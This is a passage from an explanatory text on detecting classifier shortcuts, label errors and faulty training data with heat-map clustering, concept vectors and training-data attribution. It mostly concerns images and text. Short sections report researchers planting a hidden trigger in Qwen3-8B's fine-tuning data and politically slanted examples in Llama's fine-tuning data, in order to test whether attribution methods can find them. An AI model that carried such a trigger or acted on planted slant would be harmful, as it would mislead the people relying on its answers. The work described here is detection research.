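Suppose seven of ten maps highlight a horse and three highlight the bottom left corner. If no links run between the two groups, $L$ has exactly two eigenvalues of zero, one for each group. If a few weak links join them, the second eigenvalue rises slightly above zero but stays well below the third. A large jump between neighbouring eigenvalues, called an eigengap, therefore suggests how many groups there are.

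SpRAy clusters the heat maps rather than the photographs. Photographs of a horse in a stable and a horse clearing a fence look very different, but their heat maps will look alike if the classifier relied on the same corner of both.

Another approach is to look for images that produce unusual activations inside the network, without using explanations. Anders and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They added a tiny patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images, trained a network, and applied an outlier detector that other researchers had designed to find sabotaged training data. It detected the patched images barely better than chance. In a second version, they put the patch on a tenth of all the images and relabelled those as aeroplanes, and the detector found them perfectly. A frog labelled "aeroplane" stands out among aeroplanes far more than a real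 aeroplane with a patch in the corner does. Shortcuts usually appear in genuine, correctly labelled examples of a class, so they are hard to find this way.

### The horse watermark

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers trained on it, a deep neural network and an older kind of classifier called a Fisher vector model. Both recognised horses well on the test images.

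For some horse photographs, the neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. Nobody had noticed the tags because people don't normally check every photograph in a dataset of nearly 10,000.

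When Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on the Fisher vector model's maps for horses, it produced four clusters:

- maps that highlighted a horse and rider;
- maps that highlighted a source tag in upright photographs;
- maps that highlighted wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding;
- maps that highlighted a source tag in wide photographs.

The tag probably forms two clusters because shrinking the maps to a common shape puts it in different places. The hurdles are a less clear-cut problem because they have a real connection with horses, but a classifier that relies on them could still miss a horse in a field.

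The researchers tested the tag's influence by altering images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs substantially weakened the Fisher vector model's prediction of "horse" but left the neural network's prediction almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector model had correctly classified as a car, the model's prediction changed to "horse".

The second alteration is more convincing. Hiding any part of an image can disrupt a classifier, so the cut itself may have changed the result, although that is less likely here because it did not affect the neural network. General disruption would hardly explain why a car with a tag was classified as a horse in particular.

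The researchers had already found the tag by reading individual maps, so the neural network's maps for aeroplanes are better evidence that SpRAy can discover shortcuts. The network accepts only square images, so the software fills out the borders of photographs of other shapes. For aeroplanes, the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this, and found it only when SpRAy put the maps that showed it in a separate cluster. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. A search of the original photographs would have missed this cue, because the software added the borders when it prepared the images for the network.

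### What the ImageNet search found

ImageNet's best-known version has 1,000 classes, too many for anyone to compare the eigenvalues of each by hand. Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy with a score that ranks the classes. It compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them, averaged over several ways of clustering the same maps. A high score means that the network seems to recognise some members of the class in a markedly different way from the others. They applied this to VGG-16, a widely used neural network, and inspected the most distinct clusters:

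| Class | What images in an unusual cluster shared |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre and a second watermark at the bottom right |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Stole | A mannequin, with high scores on its head |
| Laptop | The same computer-drawn laptop on a white background, with different patterns on the lid |
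| Swimming trunks | A man's upper body |

To check the ranking, the researchers manually looked for suspicious cues in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 picked at random. High scores were a strong sign of a suspicious cue, but some of the lowest-scoring classes had one too. The researchers acknowledge that their judgments of what counted as suspicious were subjective.

An unusual cluster does not always indicate a shortcut. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of the trunks. The men's upper bodies were in the third cluster, which came from scores on an intermediate layer of the network. Anders and colleagues suggest that complicated cues separate best in deeper layers, while simple ones such as borders separate best in maps of the image itself.

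A highlighted cue may also matter less than its heat map suggests. Working with 100 of the classes, the researchers added suspected cues to every validation image and measured the network's accuracy. Adding the outlines of jigsaw pieces, a cue from the "jigsaw puzzle" class, made accuracy collapse. To their surprise, the garbage truck watermark had only a slight effect. Whether the jigsaw outlines are a shortcut is debatable because, as the researchers note, nothing else identifies a jigsaw puzzle in many of those pictures.

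Planting a shortcut in the data gives some idea of how often SpRAy misses one. Anders and colleagues took MNIST, a dataset of white handwritten digits on black, and coloured 20 percent of the examples of one digit. They did this for each of the ten digits in turn, training a new network each time. SpRAy clearly separated the coloured examples for six of the digits. For 2 and 4, the networks had hardly learned to use the colour, so there was little to find. But the network trained with coloured 8s often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, and SpRAy did not reveal the shortcut.

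The work has become easier since then. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three free programs that compute the heat maps, cluster them and display the results in a web browser. Someone still has to compare the clusters and decide which cues are improper. The cluster assignments can then also serve as labels for which images contain a cue, which helps repair the model.

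### When a whole class shares the cue

SpRAy looks for differences among images of the same class. The source tag stood out because only a fifth of the horse photographs had one. If every horse photograph had had the tag in the same place, the maps might all have looked alike and formed a single cluster.

A shortcut can recur throughout a dataset when developers take each class from a different source. Many early datasets for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays combined images of infected patients from one collection with images of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, trained classifiers on data of this kind. The classifiers were highly accurate on held-out images from the same sources but performed much worse on images from other hospitals. Heat maps often highlighted areas outside the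 lungs, including the letters that radiographers place on a film to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of those letters differed between the collections, so a classifier could use them to identify an image's source and therefore its label.

When a cue is this common, a few heat maps may be enough to raise suspicion, and researchers can then test that suspicion on films from new hospitals.

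### Testing for a property someone has named

Heat maps show where a cue is, but some properties have no particular place in an image. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures how much a model's prediction of a class depends on a property the user chooses. A hospital could use it to test whether its pneumonia classifier responds to the metal tag on some of its films.

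1. Collect one set of films with the tag and another without it.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Its weights form the concept vector $v$, a direction that leads from "no tag" towards "tag".
4. Take films from the class of interest and calculate how the class score would change if their activations moved slightly along $v$.

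If $a$ is a film's activations at that layer and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns activations into a score for pneumonia, the last step computes

$$S(x)=\nabla h(a)\cdot v$$

For a layer with two units, let $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and let the gradient be $(0.5,\,0.25)$. Then $S=0.3+0.2=0.5$, so moving the activations towards "tag" raises the pneumonia score. The TCAV score is the share of films in the class for which $S$ is positive. If $S$ is positive for 90 of 100 pneumonia films, the TCAV score is 0.9.

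The score measures how often the property pushes one way but not how strongly. Even a meaningless direction will produce some score, so users should compare the result with scores for directions fitted to random sets of images.

The direction may also represent something other than the intended property. If the films with a tag are also darker, a vector fitted to them may partly represent darkness. Anders and colleagues had a similar problem with a coloured pattern in ImageNet's pictures of ocarinas, a kind of flute. They fitted a concept vector to the pattern and trained the network to ignore that direction, but it kept using parts of the pattern. They suspected that the pattern varied too much between pictures or that their examples hadn't captured it precisely.

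A bigger limitation of TCAV for finding data faults is that the user must think of a property before testing it. Someone would have had to suspect the blue borders in the aeroplane class before collecting examples of them to test. TCAV is therefore more useful for checking a suspected fault than for discovering one. Users can combine SpRAy and TCAV by using the examples in a SpRAy cluster to fit a concept vector, as Anders and colleagues did.

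### Letting the model's mistakes propose the cue

Two methods from 2026 are also meant to identify which shortcuts to suspect. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes the one for images, which starts from the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier relies partly on the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and it labels a duck in a wood as a landbird. The duck's features are all present, so the missing evidence for "waterbird" is probably water. A change in the activations calculated to correct the mistake should therefore add evidence of water.

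To apply this method, the user needs images with correct class labels but doesn't have to label possible cues or name concepts in advance. For each class, the software cuts the images that the classifier assigned to that class into patches and records the patches' activations. It then looks for a small number of concept vectors, ten in the bird experiment, that can be added together in different amounts to approximate all those activations. The amounts can't be negative, so a concept is either present to some degree or absent.

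The software next takes each misclassified image, with activations $a$ and classification error $L$, and computes altered activations

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$$

where $d$ is the size of the step. This changes the activations in the direction that reduces the error and leaves the model itself alone. For a given class, the software measures how often the step switches a concept on in images that the classifier wrongly left out of the class, minus how often it switches the concept off. It makes the opposite calculation for images that the classifier wrongly included. The bias score is the average of the two results. If the step adds "water" to 70 percent of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 60 percent of the landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat anything above 0.55 as suspect.

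They tested the method on three datasets in which a known cue matched the label in 95 percent of the training images. In a version of MNIST with coloured digits, the cue is the colour. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images, it is the background, which is either land or water. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. To find out whether the suspect concepts affected the classifier, the researchers removed them from the activations and measured accuracy again. For comparison, they also removed the same number of concepts chosen at random. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue that the classifier handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. Removing the suspect concepts had mixed results on the coloured digits. The table shows the results for the other two datasets.

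| | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 82.1% | 45.9% | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| Suspect concepts removed | 86.4% | 63.8% | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| Random concepts removed | 84.8% | 43.7% | 94.1% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the method found concepts the classifier was misusing. The patches that most strongly activated these concepts showed vegetation for landbirds and the sea for waterbirds. The CelebA result is less convincing. When random concepts were removed, the worst-group figure had an uncertainty of 17.9 points, so the advantage of removing the suspect concepts instead could be chance. The suspect concepts also correlated only weakly with gender. Their patches mostly showed the shape and length of hair, which may partly stand in for gender. Vitry and colleagues think that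 a method built on small patches struggles with a property spread across the whole face.

The method also needs enough mistakes to analyze. A classifier may make very few on the available images, even if it relies heavily on a shortcut that those images share. Vitry and colleagues suggest using deliberately difficult images in such cases.

### Letting a language model propose the cue

For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to suggest the cues. Its main test is on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

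The language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, so software can count exactly how often the pattern occurs with each label. UNMASK discards duplicates and faulty code, keeps patterns that occur with a label more often than chance would explain, and repeats the statistical test on a separate portion of the data. Ravuru and Srivastava ended up with ten patterns from 625 proposals for MNLI.

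At that point, the evidence concerns only the dataset. For example, when the second sentence contains a negation, the odds that the pair is labelled a contradiction are 2.86 times as high as when it doesn't, but a classifier trained on these data may or may not have learned this association. UNMASK checks this in two stages. It first tests whether the classifier gives the associated label unusually often to pairs that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. All ten patterns passed this stage for both classifiers tested, BERT and RoBERTa.

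The second stage tests whether the pattern causally affects the classifier's prediction. GPT-4o, a language model, rewrites an example to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The line of code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model judges whether the relationship between the sentences is unchanged. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. UNMASK then measures how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 of the accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

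BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The largest effect came from pairs whose sentences share more than two words, where removing the overlap lowered the probability of "follows from" by 15 percentage points on average. Removing negations lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.9 points. Three patterns associated with contradictions affected BERT but had almost no effect on RoBERTa. Counting words in the dataset could not have revealed this difference, because both models had learned from the same data.

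The pattern that failed for both classifiers was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Of the ten patterns, it had the strongest statistical link to a label, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong link in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is a doubtful example, because removing it still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as removing negations. The pattern occurs in only 1 percent of contradictions, so there may have been too few cases for a statistically significant result.

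The causal check is also limited by the rewriting. Removing one pattern may change other things in the example, and when several patterns occur in the same example, GPT-4o removes them together. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit for any single pattern.

In a further test on film reviews, UNMASK found words such as "stupid" and "superb" that were strongly associated with negative or positive labels. Rewriting reviews to remove these words changed the classifier's output by less than one percentage point on average, and none of the patterns tested passed the causal check. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success, since such words are a legitimate part of judging a review. But each rewritten review had to express the same opinion in other words. The test therefore shows that the classifier can give nearly the same output without "stupid", but not how much the word affects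 the output when it is present.

UNMASK can propose only patterns that fit in a line of code, which rules out cues such as topic or writing style. It also can't determine whether a cue is improper. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, it found that classifiers relied on mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation. These are shortcuts, because mentioning a group doesn't make a comment toxic. The classifiers also relied on insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing these had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. An insult is a fairly good reason to call a comment toxic, so a developer who treated every cue UNMASK found as a fault would train the classifier to ignore part of what it should detect.

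## Tracing a conclusion back to training examples

Training data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to a particular output, so an investigator who finds a strange conclusion can start with the examples that contributed most to it. A heat map, by contrast, identifies a cue that someone then has to search for in the training data.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use influence functions to estimate how a model's output would change if one example had never been in the training set. The estimate is made from the existing model. Measuring the change directly would require deleting the example and training again, so testing every image in a dataset of 50,000 would mean training 50,000 more models. Influence functions come from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s used them on very small datasets.

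### The influence function

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, a measure of how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is on example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ examples:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and minimise $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. The best parameters move slightly, to $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. The slope at a minimum is zero, so

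$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ must be zero too. At $\epsilon=0$, that gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each parameter. The gradient is the slope of the loss, and the Hessian measures how quickly that slope changes as the parameters move. One example can shift the parameters far where the loss is nearly flat, but not where it curves sharply, because there a small move makes the model much worse on the other examples.

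Each example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing it corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. To estimate the effect on the loss for a particular input $z_{\text{test}}$, multiply by the gradient of that loss:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

In an invented example, the model is a single number $\theta$, the training data are 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the loss is $(\theta-x)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 2. For the 5, the gradient is $2(2-5)=-6$. The second derivative of the loss is 2 for every example, so the Hessian is 2. The derivative is therefore $-(-6)/2=3$, and the formula predicts that removing the 5 will change the estimate by $-\tfrac14\times3=-0.75$. The true change is −1, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 1.

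The prediction falls short because the formula extends a straight line from the original estimate, while the real path curves. For a mean, the formula divides by $n$ where the exact answer divides by $n-1$, so with 1,000 examples the error would be only 0.1 percent. The effect of removing several examples together is harder to predict. The formula gives +0.25 for removing one of the 1s, so the predictions for that 1 and the 5 add up to −0.5, but removing both actually changes the mean by −1. Koh and Liang left the influence of large groups, such as all the patients from one hospital, as an open question.

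### From one misclassified child to four patients

A neural network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid computing it in full by approximating the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test gradient and reusing the result for every training example. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it, but neither is normally true of neural networks. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a network that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes measured by retraining. This is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters.

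Koh and Liang's most useful demonstration for data faults used hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients. They trained a logistic regression model to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The records included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, leaving three returns among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients didn't expose the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when they picked one misclassified child and computed every training example's influence on that prediction, the four remaining children had scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest.

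Here, 20 children were deliberately left out of the training data, and the scores don't identify them. An investigator has to notice that the top four patients are all children and ask whether four are enough.

The most influential examples may also look irrelevant. In a network trained to distinguish dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise one fish were pictures of dogs. Such an explanation may be faithful to the model but of little use to a person.

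### Following the training process, or sampling it

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian altogether. Most models learn in many small steps, each of which moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on a few examples. If a step on training example $z$ also reduces the loss on the input $z'$ under investigation, $z$ gets credit for the reduction. If the step increases that loss, $z$ gets a negative score. Their method, TracIn, estimates these credits from checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training:

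$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{i}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the step size. The product is positive when the two examples push the parameters in similar directions.

In the example with the four numbers, suppose developers saved checkpoints when the estimate was 0.5 and when it was 2, with a step size of 0.1. The input under investigation has a true value of 1. At the first checkpoint the estimate is too low, so a step towards 5 reduces the error. The gradients for the 5 and the input are −9 and −1, and their product is 9. At the second checkpoint the estimate is too high, so a step towards 5 increases the error, and the product is $-6\times2=-12$. The TracIn score for the 5 is $0.1\times(9-12)=-0.3$.

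The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) contrasts TracIn with earlier methods, which define influence by changing the training set. TracIn keeps the set fixed and tracks the parameters during training. The difference matters when a dataset contains duplicates. Deleting one of two copies of a mislabelled photograph, for example, may change almost nothing, because the other copy has the same effect. An influence function can therefore give both copies low scores, whereas TracIn scores each copy by the training steps that used it.

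*Datamodels* (2022) describes a method that treats a training set much as LIME treats an input, by leaving parts out and fitting a simple model to the results:

1. Train a model on a random subset of the training data.
2. Record its output for the input under investigation.
3. Repeat with many other subsets.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset.

Each training example's weight in the regression is its score. Researchers keep some of the subsets out of the fit and check whether the weights predict the outputs of models trained on them. According to *DsDm* (2024), which uses datamodels to select training data, the regression recovers the right weights if there are enough subsets, but this takes a lot of compute because each subset requires a training run.

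### Finding label errors

Self-influence, which is an example's influence on the model's loss for that same example, can be used to search for label errors without starting from a strange conclusion. In the set 1, 1, 1 and 5, the size of the self-influence is $6^2/2=18$ for the 5 and $2^2/2=2$ for each 1. The 1s all pull the estimate away from 5, so how well the model fits the 5 depends heavily on the 5 itself. Similarly, how well a model fits a photograph of a dog labelled "bird" depends heavily on that photograph, because the correctly labelled dogs all pull the model away from that label.

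An investigator computes the self-influence of every example, sorts the list from highest to lowest, inspects as many as time allows and corrects any wrong labels. Koh and Liang tested this on a spam filter's 4,147 training emails after flipping 10 percent of the labels. Inspecting the emails in order of self-influence repaired the dataset faster than inspecting those with the highest training loss first, and much faster than inspecting them in random order.

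Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. For 10 percent of the images, they replaced the correct label with the incorrect one that a trained model scored highest, which reduced the accuracy of a newly trained network from 93.4 to 87.0 percent. More than 80 percent of the wrong labels were in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking. For influence functions and a third method, the figure was below 50 percent, although the influence functions used only the network's last layer because the full Hessian required too much computation. Someone who inspected 10,000 images in TracIn's order would find over 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, compared with about 1,000 in a random order, but would also inspect nearly 6,000 correctly labeled images.

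If developers have a small set of examples with verified labels, they can rank the rest by how much each one harms the model's performance on that set. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, did this on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 trusted images and 45,000 others, a fifth of which had wrong labels. They could measure performance on the trusted images by the loss, the raw score of the correct class, or the margin between that score and the highest score among the other classes. The table shows the share of images in the top tenth of each ranking that had wrong labels.

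| Method | Loss | Raw score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence function | 65% | 49% | 78% |

A random selection contained 20 percent. Loss is the usual choice, but it wasn't the best one for either method. Removing the top tenth of the images and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.20 points when TracIn used the raw score, but by only 1.06 points when it used the loss. Removing random images lowered accuracy.

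Confident learning finds label errors without any explanation method. It needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities for examples that the model didn't train on. Developers can get these by splitting the dataset into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others. The method sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class among the examples with its label. For example, if photographs labeled "dog" get an average probability of 0.8 for "dog", and a photograph labeled "bird" gets 0.9 for "dog", confident learning flags that photograph as probably showing a dog.

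Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled examples can be detected without using influence. The experiments above compare influence methods with each other, with similarity scores, with training loss and with chance, so they give no reason to prefer self-influence to confident learning for simply cleaning a dataset. Influence scores are more useful for finding out which conclusions a wrong label affected.

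Either method will also flag some examples that are correct but unusual. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) found influence functions disappointing for explaining single conclusions. This may be because, according to earlier work they cite, the highest-scoring examples are often mislabelled or atypical, and the same ones rank highest for many different inputs. That helps in a search for label errors, but it makes the list less useful for explaining why the model misjudged a particular photograph.

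### Variation between training runs

Training involves chance, because the initial parameters are random and software shuffles the order of the examples. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of a 1. One of these images got a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. Over repeated runs, influence functions, TracIn and a newer method called TRAK all gave inconsistent sets of influential examples.

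Averaging over runs doesn't fully solve this. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by a full point but only in one run out of ten. Both average 0.1 points. A developer who will retrain once should remove the first, but one who will retrain many times and keep the best model should remove the second.

Panda and colleagues therefore define influence through a statistical test. If many models were trained with an example and many without it, the example would be influential if the results of the two groups were easy to tell apart. Their method, f-INE, approximates this test in a single training run. Throughout training, it records how well the gradient for the input agrees with the gradients of a batch that includes the example and of a batch that doesn't. It then compares the full sets of measurements, including their extremes,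 while other methods compare only averages.

f-INE was about as good as TracIn at finding mislabelled digits. In a test with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, it did better than LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models. The researchers added 50 instructions with answers slanted against Joe Biden to the model's fine-tuning data. The first fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 percent of them, compared with 44 percent for LESS. f-INE's scores also varied less between runs, though there were only three runs to compare.

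### Errors in following the training process

TracIn and related methods usually assume that training takes plain gradient steps, but most current models train with AdamW, an optimiser that also uses past gradients and scales the step separately for each parameter. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch on a more elaborate method related to TracIn, which also tracks how a change at one step affects later steps. They retrained models with one example left out of one step, ranked the actual effects, and compared that ranking with the estimated one using rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

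| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain steps | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Accounting for the optimiser improved the scores in every case, but they were still poor at the higher learning rates. Most of the remaining error comes from straight-line approximation, which also gave −0.75 instead of −1 for the four numbers. The error grows with the size of each step and the number of steps that follow, so scores tend to be less reliable for examples seen early in training.

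### Several questions under one name

Two methods can also give different results without either being wrong. Li and colleagues point out that an influence score depends on three choices: which behaviour to trace, what to do to the training example, and how the model responds to the change. They tested a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could compute influence exactly. Ranking training examples by their effect on the loss gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on a raw score. Deleting examples gave a different order from increasing their weight. The ranking for a single extra training step, which is close to what TracIn measures at one checkpoint, was almost uncorrelated with the ranking for the full re-optimisation that an influence function estimates.

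The choice of which behaviour to trace also had large effects in a language model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions after planting wrong answers in some examples and mismatched explanations in others. They scored each ranking of the training examples on a scale where 1 is perfect. For finding the wrong answers, tracing the model's score for the answer gave results between 0.64 and 0.94, while tracing its loss on the explanation gave 0.11 to 0.13. For finding the mismatched explanations, tracing the loss on the explanation worked better, scoring 0.596 with one method compared with 0.242 for tracing the answer. An investigator tracing a bad response therefore has to decide which part of it was bad.

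With a suitable choice, the scores can identify examples that cause a behaviour. In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted examples that made the same model give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. The trigger worked 80.9 percent of the time. After they removed the top tenth of TracIn's ranking and retrained the model, the trigger worked about 5 percent of the time, and accuracy on normal questions hardly changed.

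Removing documents doesn't always work so well. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, discuss other researchers' attempt to make a small language model less toxic. Dropping the tenth of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by a third but noticeably damaged the model's command of ordinary text. Some of the high-scoring documents were harmless text with a few stray words that raised the score. Matlin and colleagues argue that removing, reweighting and replacing data are separate interventions, and that an estimate for one doesn't justify using another.

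### Comparison with a text search

One can also look for the source of a language model's answer by searching the training text for the same words, which takes much less computation than gradient-based attribution. BM25, a standard search formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. It does better than gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and worse on others.

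Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, looked for the reason by controlling the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the model could learn each fact only from the documents that stated it. When each fact had one document, TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10 percent. EK-FAC, an influence function with an approximate Hessian, fell from 70 to 45 percent. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the form of the question reduced TRAK's success to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names. It would have fewer shared words to match if a fault recurred in many different wordings.

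Part of the gradient methods' weakness comes from the usual loss for language models. If the model predicts a word with probability $p$, the gradient of that loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Once the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the key word with probability 0.99, the usual gradient for that word is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The word that taught the model the fact then adds almost nothing to the document's score, and averaging over the rest of the document buries it further. In one setting, a simple gradient comparison found 1 percent of the right documents. Using the log-odds loss raised this to 35 percent, and also counting only each document's ten highest-scoring words raised it to 100 percent.

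Switching to the log-odds loss also helped on an existing benchmark of factual questions. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Accuracy on the facts fell by 8 percent when TRAK used the usual score and by 40 percent when it used the log-odds loss. Counting only the top words made little further difference on this benchmark, so it may help only on some datasets. Running a text search first takes little compute, and a document that ranks high in both the search and TRAK is a good place to start reading.

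### Locating the influential part of a training image

A list of influential photographs leaves open which part of each photograph mattered. Bacha and George combine training data attribution with feature attribution to find out. They score a training image by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the gradient for the test image, which measures how closely the two directions agree:

$$S=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}),\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{train}})\big)$$

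Training feature attribution then calculates how $S$ would change with each pixel of the training image and displays the result as a heat map on that image. The map also depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, it highlights the person when the test image shows a person and the dog when it shows a dog.

To test the maps, Bacha and George took 1,000 pairs of training and test images. For each pair, they kept only the highest-scoring 20 percent of pixels in the training image, trained the model on the resulting image for one step and measured its loss on the test image. On average, the loss fell by 0.078. When they kept a random 20 percent instead, it rose by 0.083. The maps therefore locate pixels that matter for a single training step, though retraining the whole model would give stronger evidence.

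The method can expose a shortcut that a heat map of the test image cannot. Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep, then trained a classifier to tell sheep from cows. The classifier often mistook sheep without a square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM, a common heat map method, mainly highlighted the sheep. It couldn't highlight the square that caused the error because the test image didn't contain one. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and their heat maps highlighted it. Like the snow in the husky and wolf study, the square was easy to recognise, and the researchers already knew about it.

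In a case without a planted fault, a classifier mistook a sheep for a dog. One of the two most harmful training images was a dalmatian, which looks somewhat like the sheep. The other showed a dog and a sheep together, and the map highlighted the dog. That image's label was incomplete and should be corrected if it recorded only the dog, but the image was a sound example if the label recorded both animals. The map alone doesn't show which animals the label recorded.

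## Finding faults in the data that shape language models

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Post-training, the later stages that turn it into an assistant, uses smaller datasets from many sources. One may teach the model to write code, another to refuse dangerous requests, and another to correct false claims. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that the model also learns the incidental features that distinguish each of these datasets, or "chunks".

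The resulting shortcut usually links a style of prompt to a style of answer. If the prompts in a coding dataset happen to use formal language, the model may treat formal language as a request for code, even though every example is sound. Datasets that teach a behaviour rarely include prompts for which it is inappropriate. There is also no list of suspect cues to check, because any property of a prompt could become linked to any property of an answer.

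Even when a failure is known, its trigger can be hard to identify. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues tried dozens of wordings of a similar question, 20 times each, and found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error. The model said the sum was wrong every time they asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never when they asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

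### Searching for misplaced behaviour

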